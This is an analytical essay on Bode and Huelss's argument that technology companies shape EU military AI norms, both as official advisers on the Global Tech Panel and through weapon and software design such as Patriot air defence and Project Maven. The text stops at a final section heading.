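# Bode and Huelss on how the European Union regulates military AI through the front door and the back door

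## The article's question and the EU's limited powers over military AI

Bode and Huelss (2023) argue in *Constructing expertise* that technology companies help to set the European Union's rules on military artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. EU officials openly invite company executives to advise them as experts, which is regulation through the front door. Companies also shape the rules through the back door, because their design choices influence what armed forces and governments come to accept as normal, without anyone taking a formal decision.

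Ingvild Bode is professor of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, where she directs the Center for War Studies. Hendrik Huelss is associate professor of international relations at the same centre. According to his university profile, they co-wrote the book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) and both worked on the AutoNorms research project. Bode led the project with about €1.5 million from the European Research Council. A norm is a shared standard of appropriate conduct. The project's premise, as Ruigrok explains in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (2026), is that norms come from what armed forces do as well as from what diplomats write down.

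Bode and Huelss submitted the article in April 2022, while the EU's law on AI was still a draft. The *Journal of European Public Policy* published it open access, first online in February 2023 and later in a special issue (pages 1230 to 1254). Andreas Kruck and Moritz Weiss of LMU Munich edited that issue on what they call the regulatory security state, a polity that provides security mainly through rules and expertise, and less through its own forces and a political mandate. Other contributors apply the idea to cybersecurity, arms production, vaccines and cloud computing. Bode and Huelss ask how the EU tries to regulate military AI on the basis of expertise, and their answer depends on whose expertise it uses.

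### Why there is no general EU law on military AI

The EU can act only where its member states have given it powers, and in defence they have given it few. Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Member states decide on the common security and defence policy unanimously in the Council, and the treaty rules out legislative acts in this field. The EU therefore has no obvious legal basis for a law on military AI like those it passes on food or chemicals. National governments write their own frameworks instead, according to *Automated regulatory compliance for AI systems in the security domain*, and NATO adds guidance that does not bind its members. International humanitarian law, whose core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, does bind them, and it governs an attack whether or not software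 helped to choose the target.

The AI Act, the general law on AI that the EU adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private firm is behind them (Article 2(3)). In Recital 24 of the preamble, the legislators justify this exclusion by citing the treaty's clause on national security and by noting that defence policy is subject to public international law, which they consider the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Bode and Huelss already mention the military exclusion in a note to their article. According to a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the final wording dates from the last stage of the negotiations, and disputes are likely over where national security ends and ordinary public security begins.

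The Act exempts AI used "exclusively" for military purposes, so a reconnaissance drone that recognises objects using AI falls outside it while only an army flies it. Once a border force takes over the same drone, the Act applies, but it contains no mechanism for tracking such a transfer. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act leaves a gap for military AI entering civilian life* raises the question of who decides which uses count as military. That question bears directly on Bode and Huelss's argument, because some of the largest technology firms sell to both military and civilian customers. In another note, Bode and Huelss mention that Microsoft and Amazon hold American defence contracts.

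Law is only part of the explanation, since member states could still agree on common political positions. *The EU and Military AI Governance* (2024), a working paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes the EU as more hesitant on military AI than on civilian AI. *The European Union's missing voice* (2025) offers a possible reason. It compares what Austria, France, Germany and the Netherlands did between 2019 and 2024. These governments could take military AI to the EU, the United Nations, an American-led political declaration or REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI. They wanted different policies, but all of them leaned towards flexible forums of willing states, which left the EU marginal "not by default, but by design". If that is right, thin EU rules are not in themselves a sign of corporate influence, because the governments had their own reasons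 to keep them thin.

Diplomats have spent much of their effort on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which Bode and Huelss, following the International Committee of the Red Cross, define as weapons that can select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. On 21 November 2026 a Geneva conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, ended without a commitment to binding rules on such weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that the talks will continue until 2028. Russia refused the word "negotiate", so states will now "elaborate" an instrument of unsettled legal status, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among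 the seven countries that had proposed negotiations. The EU's legislators left military AI to public international law, and states have so far failed to add a rule on autonomous weapons to it.

### Two instruments and two kinds of authority

Kruck and Weiss start with the conventional view that the EU hardly counts as a provider of security. In this view, a state protects people because it commands soldiers, police and intelligence services, and because its leaders gained that command through accepted procedures such as elections. The editors call this the positive security state. The EU falls short by that measure because it has few forces and a narrow mandate. Kruck and Weiss reply that the conventional view conflates two things that can vary separately.

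One dimension is the policy instrument. A government can provide security with its own capacities, or it can write rules that lead others, often firms, to provide it. The other dimension is the foundation of authority, the reason people accept a decision as binding. Authority is political when people recognise someone's right to decide because of the office they hold, for example through election, and epistemic when they recognise someone's right to decide, or to guide decisions, because of their supposed expertise.

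States can protect critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, with similar instruments but justify them differently. In France the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, manages this protection in the name of the prime minister and answers directly to him or her. Many other European states rely on technical experts, who make decisions as well as give advice. Kruck and Weiss regard the instruments in the two cases as similar. A grid operator in either kind of country might face much the same duty, such as reporting an intrusion within a fixed time. Only the justification would differ, since the duty would rest on the standing of the prime minister's office in France and on the skill of the experts who drew it up in the other states. The table compares these cases with two invented ones in which the state defends the grid itself.

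| | Political authority | Epistemic authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Own capacities** | A minister orders a military cyber unit to defend the grid (invented) | A technical agency runs the grid's defences because everyone accepts that it is the most skilled (invented) |
| **Rules** | ANSSI manages the operators' protection in the French prime minister's name | Technical experts advise and decide on what operators must do, as in many other European states |

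The positive security state belongs in the top left cell and the regulatory security state in the bottom right. Both are ideal types, and real cases mix them. ANSSI, for example, employs specialists, and operators would presumably take its instructions less seriously if they thought it incompetent.

How a decision is justified affects who can challenge it. Any voter or member of parliament can challenge a decision justified by the office of the person who made it, but a critic generally needs to be seen as an expert to challenge one justified by expertise. Kruck and Weiss therefore conclude that elected politicians lose power relative to experts and companies as the regulatory security state grows. They name technological change as a main cause of this shift, because leaders who must answer for a threat they can hardly handle themselves turn to people who seem able to.

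In their introduction, the editors use the article on military AI to support two more specific explanations. The first concerns interests. Companies that officials regard as indispensable gain from a system of rules and expertise, and they use their access to preserve it. The second concerns ideas and is closer to what Bode and Huelss emphasise. When people discuss military AI as a technical problem, a technical solution comes to seem like the only one available, and they overlook the political choices.

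### How a company becomes an expert

Bode and Huelss ask how someone comes to count as an expert, which is a more basic question than Kruck and Weiss's question of whether authority rests on expertise. They write in their abstract that the EU's approach depends on "constructing private, corporate actors as experts". Their core contribution is the claim that experts are constructed, meaning that someone becomes an expert by being treated as one.

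An official who needs advice on a technology that nobody in her department builds might invite an executive from a firm that does. The invitation signals to others that the executive's opinion counts. A press release repeats the signal, and the next official who needs advice has a reason to call the same person. Nobody has checked whether the executive knows much about the matter on which the officials want guidance. Older research, going back to the political scientist Peter Haas's 1992 work on "epistemic communities", examined networks of professionals with recognised competence and their influence on governments. Bode and Huelss cite that work, but they study how people come to be recognised as experts.

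The executives may still know the technology well. An engineer who has built an image classifier can tell a minister how often it mistakes a bus for a tank. But building it gives her no special competence to judge whether an army may let it choose targets, which is a question of law and ethics. The argument is strongest where officials trust people on legal and moral questions because of a reputation earned on technical ones.

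Companies can also seek such a reputation. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze (2025), in *Demonstrating the Future of War*, describe a talk on the military use of AI that Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American defence firm Anduril, gave at the TED conference in April 2025. Luckey asked his audience to picture a surprise Chinese attack on Taiwan with ballistic missiles. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze treat such performances as claims to epistemic authority. A claim becomes authority only when others accept it, so the speech alone would not be enough to support Bode and Huelss's argument. They would also need evidence that officials used Luckey's forecast as a basis for policy.

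Bode and Huelss call the resulting authority "liquid", a term from the legal scholar Nico Krisch. Liquid authority is informal, shifting and spread over several actors, whereas solid authority stays with a fixed office. No treaty gives technology executives a vote on European defence, but they may influence it through an advisory group such as the Global Tech Panel, which the EU's foreign policy chief convened from 2018, or through a product that an army has already bought. This influence is hard to locate, and those who have it are hard to hold to account because citizens cannot vote out an adviser who has no formal power.

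Bode and Huelss describe the EU as both a rule-maker and a rule-taker. It sets standards when it draws up its own initiatives with the help of corporate advisers, and it adopts standards set by others when company design shapes its approach. Regulation through the back door reverses the more familiar arrangement that Kaija Schilde's article in the same special issue describes, in which the EU makes the rules for the defence market and arms firms follow them.

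The argument depends on a broad sense of "rule". Because the EU cannot legislate on military AI in general, the rules it makes are largely political positions, guidelines and conditions attached to money, and the rules it takes from others may be only habits that come with the equipment. Little of this counts as "regulation" if the word is reserved for binding law. Bode and Huelss describe a "hybrid" regulatory security state, in which governments keep their formal political authority and it mixes with the informal authority of experts.

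### The interpretive method

Bode and Huelss work interpretively, which means reading documents, speeches and practices closely to work out what they mean to the people involved and how those meanings make some decisions seem natural and others unthinkable. Researchers in this tradition do not test whether a change in one measured quantity produces a change in another. For the front door, much of the material is what the EU's diplomatic service published about the Global Tech Panel. Bode and Huelss explain in a note that they discuss certain tweets by panel members because the service had picked them out for its own articles. This choice suits their purpose, because the selection is evidence of whose views the service wanted to display. It is poor evidence of what the panel as a whole thought, and they acknowledge in the same note that it leaves out a broader perspective.

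Secrecy limits what anyone can learn about the back door. Ruigrok reports that for AutoNorms, Bode's team read manufacturers' press releases, technical brochures and interviews with company representatives, and compared military systems with civilian ones that are better documented publicly. They also attended UN meetings and talked informally with diplomats. Brochures show how a maker wants buyers to think about a weapon, but they are a weak guide to its performance in combat. Bode also takes part in the world she studies. She served on a Dutch-financed global commission on responsible military AI and regularly speaks at UN meetings. Interpretive researchers do not usually regard such involvement as disqualifying, but it means that governments treat her, too, as an expert.

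Evidence of this kind can show that EU officials addressed executives as authorities, what vocabulary the two groups shared and which questions that vocabulary sidelined, but not that the EU would have taken a different position without the executives' involvement. To show that, a researcher would want successive dated drafts of an EU position to compare with the dates of the meetings, or a comparable policy field in which officials had consulted no companies. Kruck and Weiss go further than the method allows when they write, citing the article, that the involvement of technology companies has "constrained more effective regulation" of military AI by the EU. The four governments that preferred to deal with the subject elsewhere may have constrained regulation just as much.

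## Technology executives as official advisers

Bode and Huelss base their account of the front door largely on the Global Tech Panel. Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, convened it in 2018 because she thought diplomats could no longer handle new technology alone. Inviting company leaders and publicizing their views gave them standing in decisions on military AI.

### From the first invitation to dinner with ministers

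Mogherini's letters to the members show how this worked. The EEAS (2019), the EU's diplomatic service, released fuller versions of four of them after a proposal from the European Ombudsman (2019), who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In her invitation of May 2018, Mogherini wrote that technology leaders, some of them on the panel, had identified real challenges with autonomous weapons. She wanted practical suggestions to pass on to policy-makers "at top level". The panel first met in Brussels on 6 June 2018. Later that month, she told the members she was ready to take their recommendations forward in the EU, the United Nations and the G20 group of large economies.

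The EEAS listed the panel's fourteen members in *Global Tech Panel focuses on tech for human development and security* (2018). Six held senior posts at Google, its sister company DeepMind, Microsoft, Nokia, Siemens and Spotify, and four more were investors or entrepreneurs. The others were Tom Fletcher, a former British ambassador; Joy Buolamwini, who researches bias in AI; Børge Brende, president of the World Economic Forum; and Amel Karboul, who ran an education fund. Members clearly did not need technical knowledge of AI. The members from Google and Spotify, Nicklas Lundblad and Emery Simon, ran their companies' government relations, so the EU was taking expert advice from people whose job was to represent a company to bodies like the EU. None of the biographies in the EEAS's *Global Tech Panel* describes a specialist in the law of armed conflict, although Microsoft's president, Brad Smith,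 studied international law and Brende once led the Norwegian Red Cross.

In September 2018 Mogherini told the European Parliament that the panel included AI experts who had been "most vocal" about autonomous weapons, according to the EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*. In a letter to the panel that October, she wrote that she had stressed to Parliament the need to listen to the experts on "a very technical and delicate issue". She also asked the members to help shape the section on international security in the EU's forthcoming AI strategy. By calling a largely legal and moral question very technical, Mogherini made technology executives look like the natural people to ask.

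In public, the EEAS described a smaller role for the panel. Teffer reports in *Mogherini's tech experts talk more freely in secret* that an EEAS spokeswoman said the panel did not aim to contribute directly to EU legislation or policy initiatives. The EEAS therefore held that the stricter transparency rules for the European Commission's expert groups did not apply to the panel. This position is hard to reconcile with Mogherini's request for help with the strategy, or with the EEAS's own announcement that the panel would "feed into" it.

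The panel spent much of 2019 on autonomous weapons. Companies hosted some of its meetings. The members met at Microsoft's headquarters in Seattle in March (EEAS photographs, *Global Tech Panel meeting at Microsoft HQ, Seattle, 9 March 2019*, 2019), and in April they met a UN panel at Nokia's headquarters in Finland (EEAS, *Global Tech Panel and UN experts join forces to address digital challenges*, 2019). On 28 August they joined the defence ministers of the 28 member states for an informal dinner in Helsinki, the evening before the ministers discussed AI.

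In its account of that dinner, *EU defence ministers discuss AI with Global Tech Panel experts*, the EEAS said that governments could adequately understand the challenges of AI only in partnership with "tech actors and civil society". It also repeated a claim from the panel's presentation that AI was "currently reaching 1-2 % of human cognitive abilities". The EEAS gave no source for this figure, and there is no accepted scale for measuring it.

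Josep Borrell succeeded Mogherini in December 2019 but did not convene the panel until 18 February 2021, by videoconference. Agence Europe's *Mr Borrell convenes Global Tech Panel for first time* (2021) lists the recovery from Covid-19, education, health and digital change in Africa as areas of future work. The list does not include autonomous weapons, though the EEAS mentions security in general terms. The EEAS also announced another meeting "in the coming months". In July 2026, long after Borrell had left office, its web page still named him as the convener and gave the February 2021 session as the latest of six meetings. The panel has probably stopped meeting, though the EEAS does not seem to have announced its end.

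When the article came out in 2023, its main example of the front door had apparently been inactive for two years. Companies can also claim expertise without an invitation. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze describe promotional videos in which European defence start-ups such as Helsing and Quantum Systems have technical and military experts explain how their products work in combat. But these videos don't give companies the official recognition that the panel provided.

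### Whose views the EEAS displayed

To show how the EEAS publicised the experts' views, Bode and Huelss cite tweets that it embedded in its articles about the panel. They count seven tweets by five members: two each from Fletcher and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and one each from entrepreneur Cassandra Kelly, Google head Sundar Pichai and Nokia chairman Risto Siilasmaa. The EEAS used Siilasmaa's tweet twice. Counting Pichai as a member seems to be a small error, because he does not appear on the EEAS's membership lists. Google's member was Lundblad.

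Some of these tweets contain hardly any policy. After the Helsinki dinner, Kelly wrote of "Important discussions last night with EU Defence Ministers". Readers learn that ministers listen to her, but not what she advised. This doesn't weaken Bode and Huelss's argument, since saying that one attended such a meeting is enough to look like an expert. Their point about selection also has some force, because Buolamwini, the member best known for research on the harm AI can do, is not among the five.

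Seven tweets are still limited evidence, and they do not all support the same conclusion. Two of them are by Fletcher, who represented no company. The EEAS article on the September 2018 meeting in New York embedded a tweet by Mogherini but none by a panel member.

In its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, adopted in September 2018, the European Parliament asked for input from academics and civil society as well as from experts. A few weeks later, five of its members, from four political groups, wrote to Mogherini. According to Teffer, they asked her to add more academics to the panel, and a representative of a group in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main alliance of organisations seeking a ban. The letter appears to have achieved nothing, as the fourteen names on the EEAS's current list are the same as in September 2018. Fletcher did not think the balance mattered much. He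 told Teffer that those without a company behind them had "a pretty strong voice" in the discussions.

### Whether company advice weakened EU rules

Kruck and Weiss go further than the article's evidence about standing, claiming that company involvement held back more effective regulation. They attribute this to the companies' fear that strict rules would harm their future business. They add that the influence of corporate experts threatens the democratic legitimacy of EU policy in this field.

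The claim about weaker rules is true only if the EU was ready to go further and the companies held it back. The advisers' public statements do not fit this well. On the day of the panel's first meeting, Siilasmaa and Fletcher argued in The National's *The double-edged sword of technology* that governments should treat autonomous weapons like chemical and biological ones and "seek similar treaties and international enforcement". States have still not agreed on anything so strict. Three days later, in a tweet that Bode and Huelss cite, Suleyman welcomed a Korean university's decision to reverse its stance on autonomous weapons research.

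Bode and Huelss also mention in a note that the High-Level Expert Group on AI supported a treaty banning autonomous weapons. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up this separate group in 2018 to draft ethics guidelines for AI and advise on policy. Its 52 members included people from Google, IBM, Bosch, BMW and SAP, according to Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018). The group's support for the strictest option under discussion suggests that the presence of companies does not reliably soften advice.

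The companies may have given up little by making such endorsements. A firm that sells cloud storage or image recognition loses almost nothing from a ban on autonomous weapons. The same firm might fight hard against rules on software that only recommends targets to an officer, because it could well want to sell such software. This would reconcile the public statements with Kruck and Weiss's reading. But it is a conjecture about motives. Supporting it would require evidence that panel members resisted such rules, and nothing in the released letters suggests that they did.

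Evidence of such pressure can come to light. EU Reporter's *#Facebook and #Google in dock over pressure on softening European 'fake news'guidelines* (2019) covers insiders' allegations that the two companies "arm-wrestled" experts in another EU advisory group, on disinformation, into softening its guidelines. Comparable evidence about the Global Tech Panel would be testimony from a member or an official that identifies the companies, the text and the direction of the change. Without such testimony, a researcher could compare versions of the AI strategy's section on international security from before and after October 2018. The EU's statement at the UN talks in Geneva, which the EEAS published as *Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), would be another text to compare, because it dates from seventeen days after the Seattle meeting and deals with the human role in the use of lethal force.

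The panel's stated priorities included "ethical and responsible innovation" in technologies used in weapons, and in 2022 the EEAS drew up a project called *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security*. The similar wording alone proves little, because officials could have picked up the phrase "responsible innovation" in many places.

The EEAS has made the better evidence hard to get. It told the Ombudsman that it had promised the members "unconditional confidentiality" and that nobody had drawn up minutes. The Ombudsman answered that no EU institution can promise this for its documents, and she treated the follow-up letters as in substance the account of the meetings. But she accepted that the EEAS could black out members' personal views to protect their commercial interests. In the versions it finally released, the EEAS still withheld text on "suggested inputs to, or outputs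 from" the discussions, which anyone tracing the panel's influence would need. The Commission, by contrast, published *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) after that group's first meeting.

Fletcher defended the secrecy to Teffer by saying that in public everyone would "give their corporate view". He may be right, but he thereby concedes that the members had corporate views to give. The EEAS, which presented the members to the public as experts, conceded the same when it withheld their advice as commercially sensitive, arguing that publication could damage their companies.

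This makes Kruck and Weiss's worry about democratic legitimacy easier to defend than their claim about weaker rules, since a closed and lopsided process can be objectionable even if it changes nothing. They define legitimacy as acceptance by citizens and others with a stake in the policy. The evidence that the panel lacked such acceptance is suggestive at most, since five members of Parliament and one complainant objected but nobody appears to have asked a wider public. Relying on experts also does not always reduce acceptance. Kruck and Weiss cite another study in the special issue, which found that the European Medicines Agency enjoys high legitimacy. However, the agency is a public body with a formal mandate, while the panel was an informal group that Mogherini had picked herself.

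Bode and Huelss have a good reply to the objection that nobody has shown that the executives changed a rule. They can say that they are asking who gets to describe the problem, and that an executive gains this standing whether he calls for a ban or opposes one. Siilasmaa and Fletcher's article supports this reply. In it they demanded treaties, but they also wrote that governments are "not sufficiently resourced or agile" to cope alone and offered the panel as part of the answer. A reader who accepts their case for a ban may well accept their case for consulting them too. The failure to find traces of influence also means little, because officials kept no minutes and blacked out the results.

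If executives gain standing whatever they advise, we cannot infer from their standing whether EU rules became weaker or stricter, or whether they shaped how the problem was understood. Mogherini credited technology leaders with identifying the dangers of autonomous weapons, but states had been discussing those weapons at the UN for years before she sent her first invitation.

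## How the design of weapons and software sets norms

Companies can shape norms through the back door without meeting officials. A company decides which tasks a machine performs and what its operator sees. Armed forces buy the system, train people on it and use it for years, until this division of labour between operator and machine seems normal. When diplomats or legislators eventually write rules, they start from that arrangement.

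The most detailed evidence concerns air defence. Bode and Huelss cite sources on the American Patriot system and three European ones, Crotale, Goalkeeper and SAMP/T, as well as Bode's earlier work. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined five incidents in which such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. The detailed claims about operators come from Bode and Watts, while Bode and Huelss's abstract draws a general conclusion about company design and the EU.

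### Patriot and the shrinking role of its operators

A Patriot battery tracks objects in the air by radar. Its software classifies them as aircraft or various kinds of missile, using features such as flight profile and point of origin, and shows them as symbols to two operators in a control station. In semi-automatic mode, the operators decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, once they set the system to ready, it can fire without further action from them, and they have a few seconds to stop it.

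Raytheon added a defence against ballistic missiles to its Patriot system shortly before the Gulf War of 1991, and American forces ran Patriot in automatic mode to use it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they did so because intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for people to take part in each step. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems.

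Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79 percent of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those it fired at Israel. A congressional report later put the overall figure below 9 percent. By then, according to Bode and Watts, the publicised success had led the army to trust the automatic mode so much that it reduced the training and experience of its crews.

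On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet. The software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Its criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, but could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado also failed to answer the signal that distinguishes friend from foe. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the officer who made the decision was 22 and had just finished training. Nine days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. The two incidents, out of Patriot's eleven engagements in the invasion, killed three airmen.

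Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before a missile defence system uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. In practice, Hawley writes, it can mean "not much more than having a warm body at the system's control station". Here the rule came before the practice instead of growing out of it, but the way Patriot works has still settled what the rule requires.

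Bode and Watts give an example of the last step, in which existing machines influence new rules. Campaigners want a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control, the standard that people must keep real control over the selection and attack of targets, although campaigners and governments dispute its exact content. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots considered whether such a treaty would affect two systems already in service, Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun. Even this group, which wants a ban, concluded that both seemed to meet the standard, because they work within tight limits, shoot at munitions and let a human override them. Bode and Watts argue that decades of such use have created an "unspoken norm" that accepts a smaller role for operators and undermines the treaty effort.

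The campaign may have been right, though. A gun that shoots down an incoming rocket endangers fewer people than a drone that searches for soldiers and attacks them, so someone can accept the gun without accepting the drone.

Bode and Watts also infer the norm largely from the way states kept upgrading these systems without reconsidering the operator's role. They worked from open sources and acknowledge that they mostly do not know the rules of engagement, so an army may have an automatic mode and seldom use it. They mention in a footnote that after the 2003 accidents the Americans began to require Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from an air force controller before firing. This counts against their inference, because the armed forces evidently did not regard the old arrangement as acceptable once Patriots had killed people on their own side, even if, as Bode and Watts add, training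 changed little.

The European systems show that design can either limit or support an operator's judgment. Crotale and Goalkeeper, both made by Thales, reportedly need about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, which leaves the operator almost no time to think. An upgrade made Goalkeeper even faster at detecting and switching targets. But Thales also offers Crotale with an infrared camera, which lets the operator see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

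### Who chose the automation

This counts as corporate influence only if companies made the important choices, which is doubtful for Patriot. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, the US Army Missile Command first developed the concept in 1961. Fast-firing guns such as Phalanx date from the 1970s, when existing defences reacted too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. In both cases the military already needed a fast response, which favoured automation whoever built the weapon.

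Governments also test what they buy. A commentator quoted by Tech Policy Press argues that military AI is already governed, because procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory". An army can use these standards to require a longer decision time or a clearer display, but it may not do so. The US Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the weakness in Patriot's friend-or-foe identification, seen in many training exercises, had never led to a robust fix.

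The argument works better for countries that import their weapons. Eighteen countries now operate Patriot, according to CSIS, and most had no part in designing it. A buyer gets the modes, displays and classification software together. Bode told Ruigrok that designers need to settle during design and testing how people will use a system, because "there are limits to what can be changed" afterwards. An importing country therefore takes rules from elsewhere, in Bode and Huelss's sense, but they may come from the US Army as much as from Raytheon.

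Neither the campaign's verdict on Iron Dome and Phalanx nor the American statute is an EU position, so neither shows that weapons already in service shaped the EU's position. A draft EU statement for the UN talks that exempted air defence systems because member states already operate them would show this, as would a diplomat's testimony that the definition had been written around equipment in service.

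### Project Maven and the limits that suppliers set

Software and its purpose are easier to change than a missile battery. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. Google worked on the project but decided in June 2018 not to renew its contract, after employees protested. The company then published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

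Bode and Huelss do not treat this retreat as lasting. They point out in their notes that the US Air Force became the lead agency for Maven and its successors, and that in 2021 Google was reportedly finalising a bid for a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge on weapons from its principles.

Maven's use has since expanded well beyond analysing footage. According to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, the Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, now helps frontline operators identify and strike targets. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* disputes the value of that assurance. The campaign group, which also helped publish Bode and Watts's study,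 argues that people rely too heavily on such software, citing press interviews with officials involved in investigating the strike on the school. Much as in the dispute over Patriot, both sides agree that a human approves the attack but disagree about how meaningful that approval is.

Whereas Google's pledge limited Google itself, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to limit its customer. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Bode described the wider trend to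 Ruigrok as a turn back towards deregulation, with "increasing pressure on companies that try to draw red lines".

Terms of use don't fit neatly into the back door. Like design choices, they come from a company and shape what soldiers do. But the company writes them deliberately, and the customer can read them, object and negotiate, which nobody can do with a habit that has formed through using a display. The difference is smaller when a company builds its terms into the product, for instance by training a model to refuse certain requests.

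Such terms can tighten norms as well as loosen them. American policy allows autonomous weapons subject to review, so Anthropic's restriction was stricter than the government's rule. It was also fragile, because a company can delete a pledge, as Google did, and a customer can find another supplier, as the Pentagon did for Maven. Such a restriction probably lasts only while the supplier is hard to replace. The division of labour in a missile battery is much more durable, since changing it requires new software, new training and perhaps new equipment.

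Bode's later work looks for ways to make practice strengthen human control. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, treats human control as an emerging norm. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, examine the human role throughout a system's life and argue that general principles now need practical content. Bode's AutoPractices project set out to provide some of that content. SIPRI (2025) hosts the project's map of practices, a step towards a toolkit that the project planned to develop with people from different professions and regions. This work assumes that armed forces and designers can change their habits deliberately, which makes the drift that Bode and Watts describe look less inevitable.

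### How far governments can regain control

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a state can overrule its suppliers. Johansen and Kruck (2025) offer a theory of when a state will want to do so in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*. Kruck also co-edited the special issue that contains Bode and Huelss's article.

They start from the premise that a government needs companies because they know more than its own staff. Strict oversight makes that knowledge less useful by slowing firms down and limiting what they can try, while loose oversight lets firms neglect what the state needs or sell it to a rival. No government can have both the most competent suppliers and the fullest control, so each arrangement disappoints someone and leads to another reform.

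Johansen and Kruck argue that the direction of the reform depends on two pressures. Fast technological change makes officials rely on private expertise, and rivalry with another great power makes them want to be in command. They test this argument on American policy towards autonomous weapons since the 1990s.

| Period | Technological change | Rivalry with China | Main form of control | Example |
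|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | State and firms develop technology together | A project for a cheap autonomous attack weapon, later abandoned |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation through voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts | The army's Future Combat Systems, with Boeing as a near-partner |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | The state builds its own capacity | The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, founded in 2018 |
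| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Hard regulation with binding rules, monitoring and sanctions | A vetted list of drones, and a ban on exporting AI chips to China |

In the second period, the army trusted Boeing and treated it so much like a partner that the Pentagon's leadership struggled to oversee the programme and eventually cancelled it. In the third period, the state tried to do more itself but could not compete with private employers for talent. Johansen and Kruck also find that party politics explains the changes poorly, since George W. Bush's light-touch approach continued under Barack Obama, and the state did the most to build its own capacity under Donald Trump.

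The theory is weakest on the third period, when technological change must have slowed for the theory to hold. As evidence, Johansen and Kruck cite a plateau in AI patents and growth in computing power at its usual pace. They then report that the computing power used in training doubled every 3.4 months in the early 2020s. But OpenAI published that figure in 2018 for the years since 2012, which would place the acceleration in the period they describe as slow. Project Maven also fits the theory poorly, because the Pentagon launched it in 2017, when the state was supposedly building its own capacity, and hired Google. They do acknowledge that the forms of control overlap in practice.

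Even if the periods are right, the findings only partly answer Bode and Huelss's argument. They show that company influence rises and falls, and that a determined government can reduce it. But most of the hard rules of the 2020s concern where drone parts come from, who may buy chips and whether a system works reliably, not how many seconds an operator has to decide or what appears on the screen. A government can therefore regain control over its suppliers without changing how work is divided between people and machines. It can also use that control to remove a limit, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

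Johansen and Kruck expect similar patterns in Britain, India and Israel, which all have armed forces to equip and ministries that write specifications. But in the EU, equipping forces and writing specifications are mainly up to the member states, so any recovery of control over suppliers would have to start with them.

### Whether "regulation" is the right word

Regulation is intentional, but much of what Bode and Watts describe seems to have happened without anyone intending it. Raytheon and the US Army wanted to hit missiles, and the operator's role shrank through successive software updates. No one at either organization appears to have set out to lower the world's standard of human control. Bode and Watts usually speak of an emerging norm, which policymakers understand without stating it. "Norm" is a better word for this than "regulation", since a norm can arise unintentionally.

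Bode and Huelss could answer that the word "regulation" makes it clear that someone is responsible. Someone chose the criteria by which the Patriot system classified a Tornado jet as a missile, and calling the result an accident of practice understates that person's responsibility. This is a fair point about the criteria, which were a rule for what the system treated as hostile. It doesn't apply to the wider belief that a few seconds and a veto are enough for human control, because no engineer wrote that belief into the software. Anthropic's terms of use were regulation in the ordinary sense, but they were signed and publicly disputed, so they hardly came through the back door.

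Citizens can challenge a regulator, but nobody decided on an unplanned norm, so someone first has to turn it into an explicit decision that people can challenge. Bode and Watts propose doing this through a treaty that would require operators to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question its recommendations. A weapon that fires six seconds after detecting a target would have trouble meeting the last condition, and governments that own one would have to say whether they planned to change it or exempt it.

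## Parliament's call for a ban and the European Defence Fund's money

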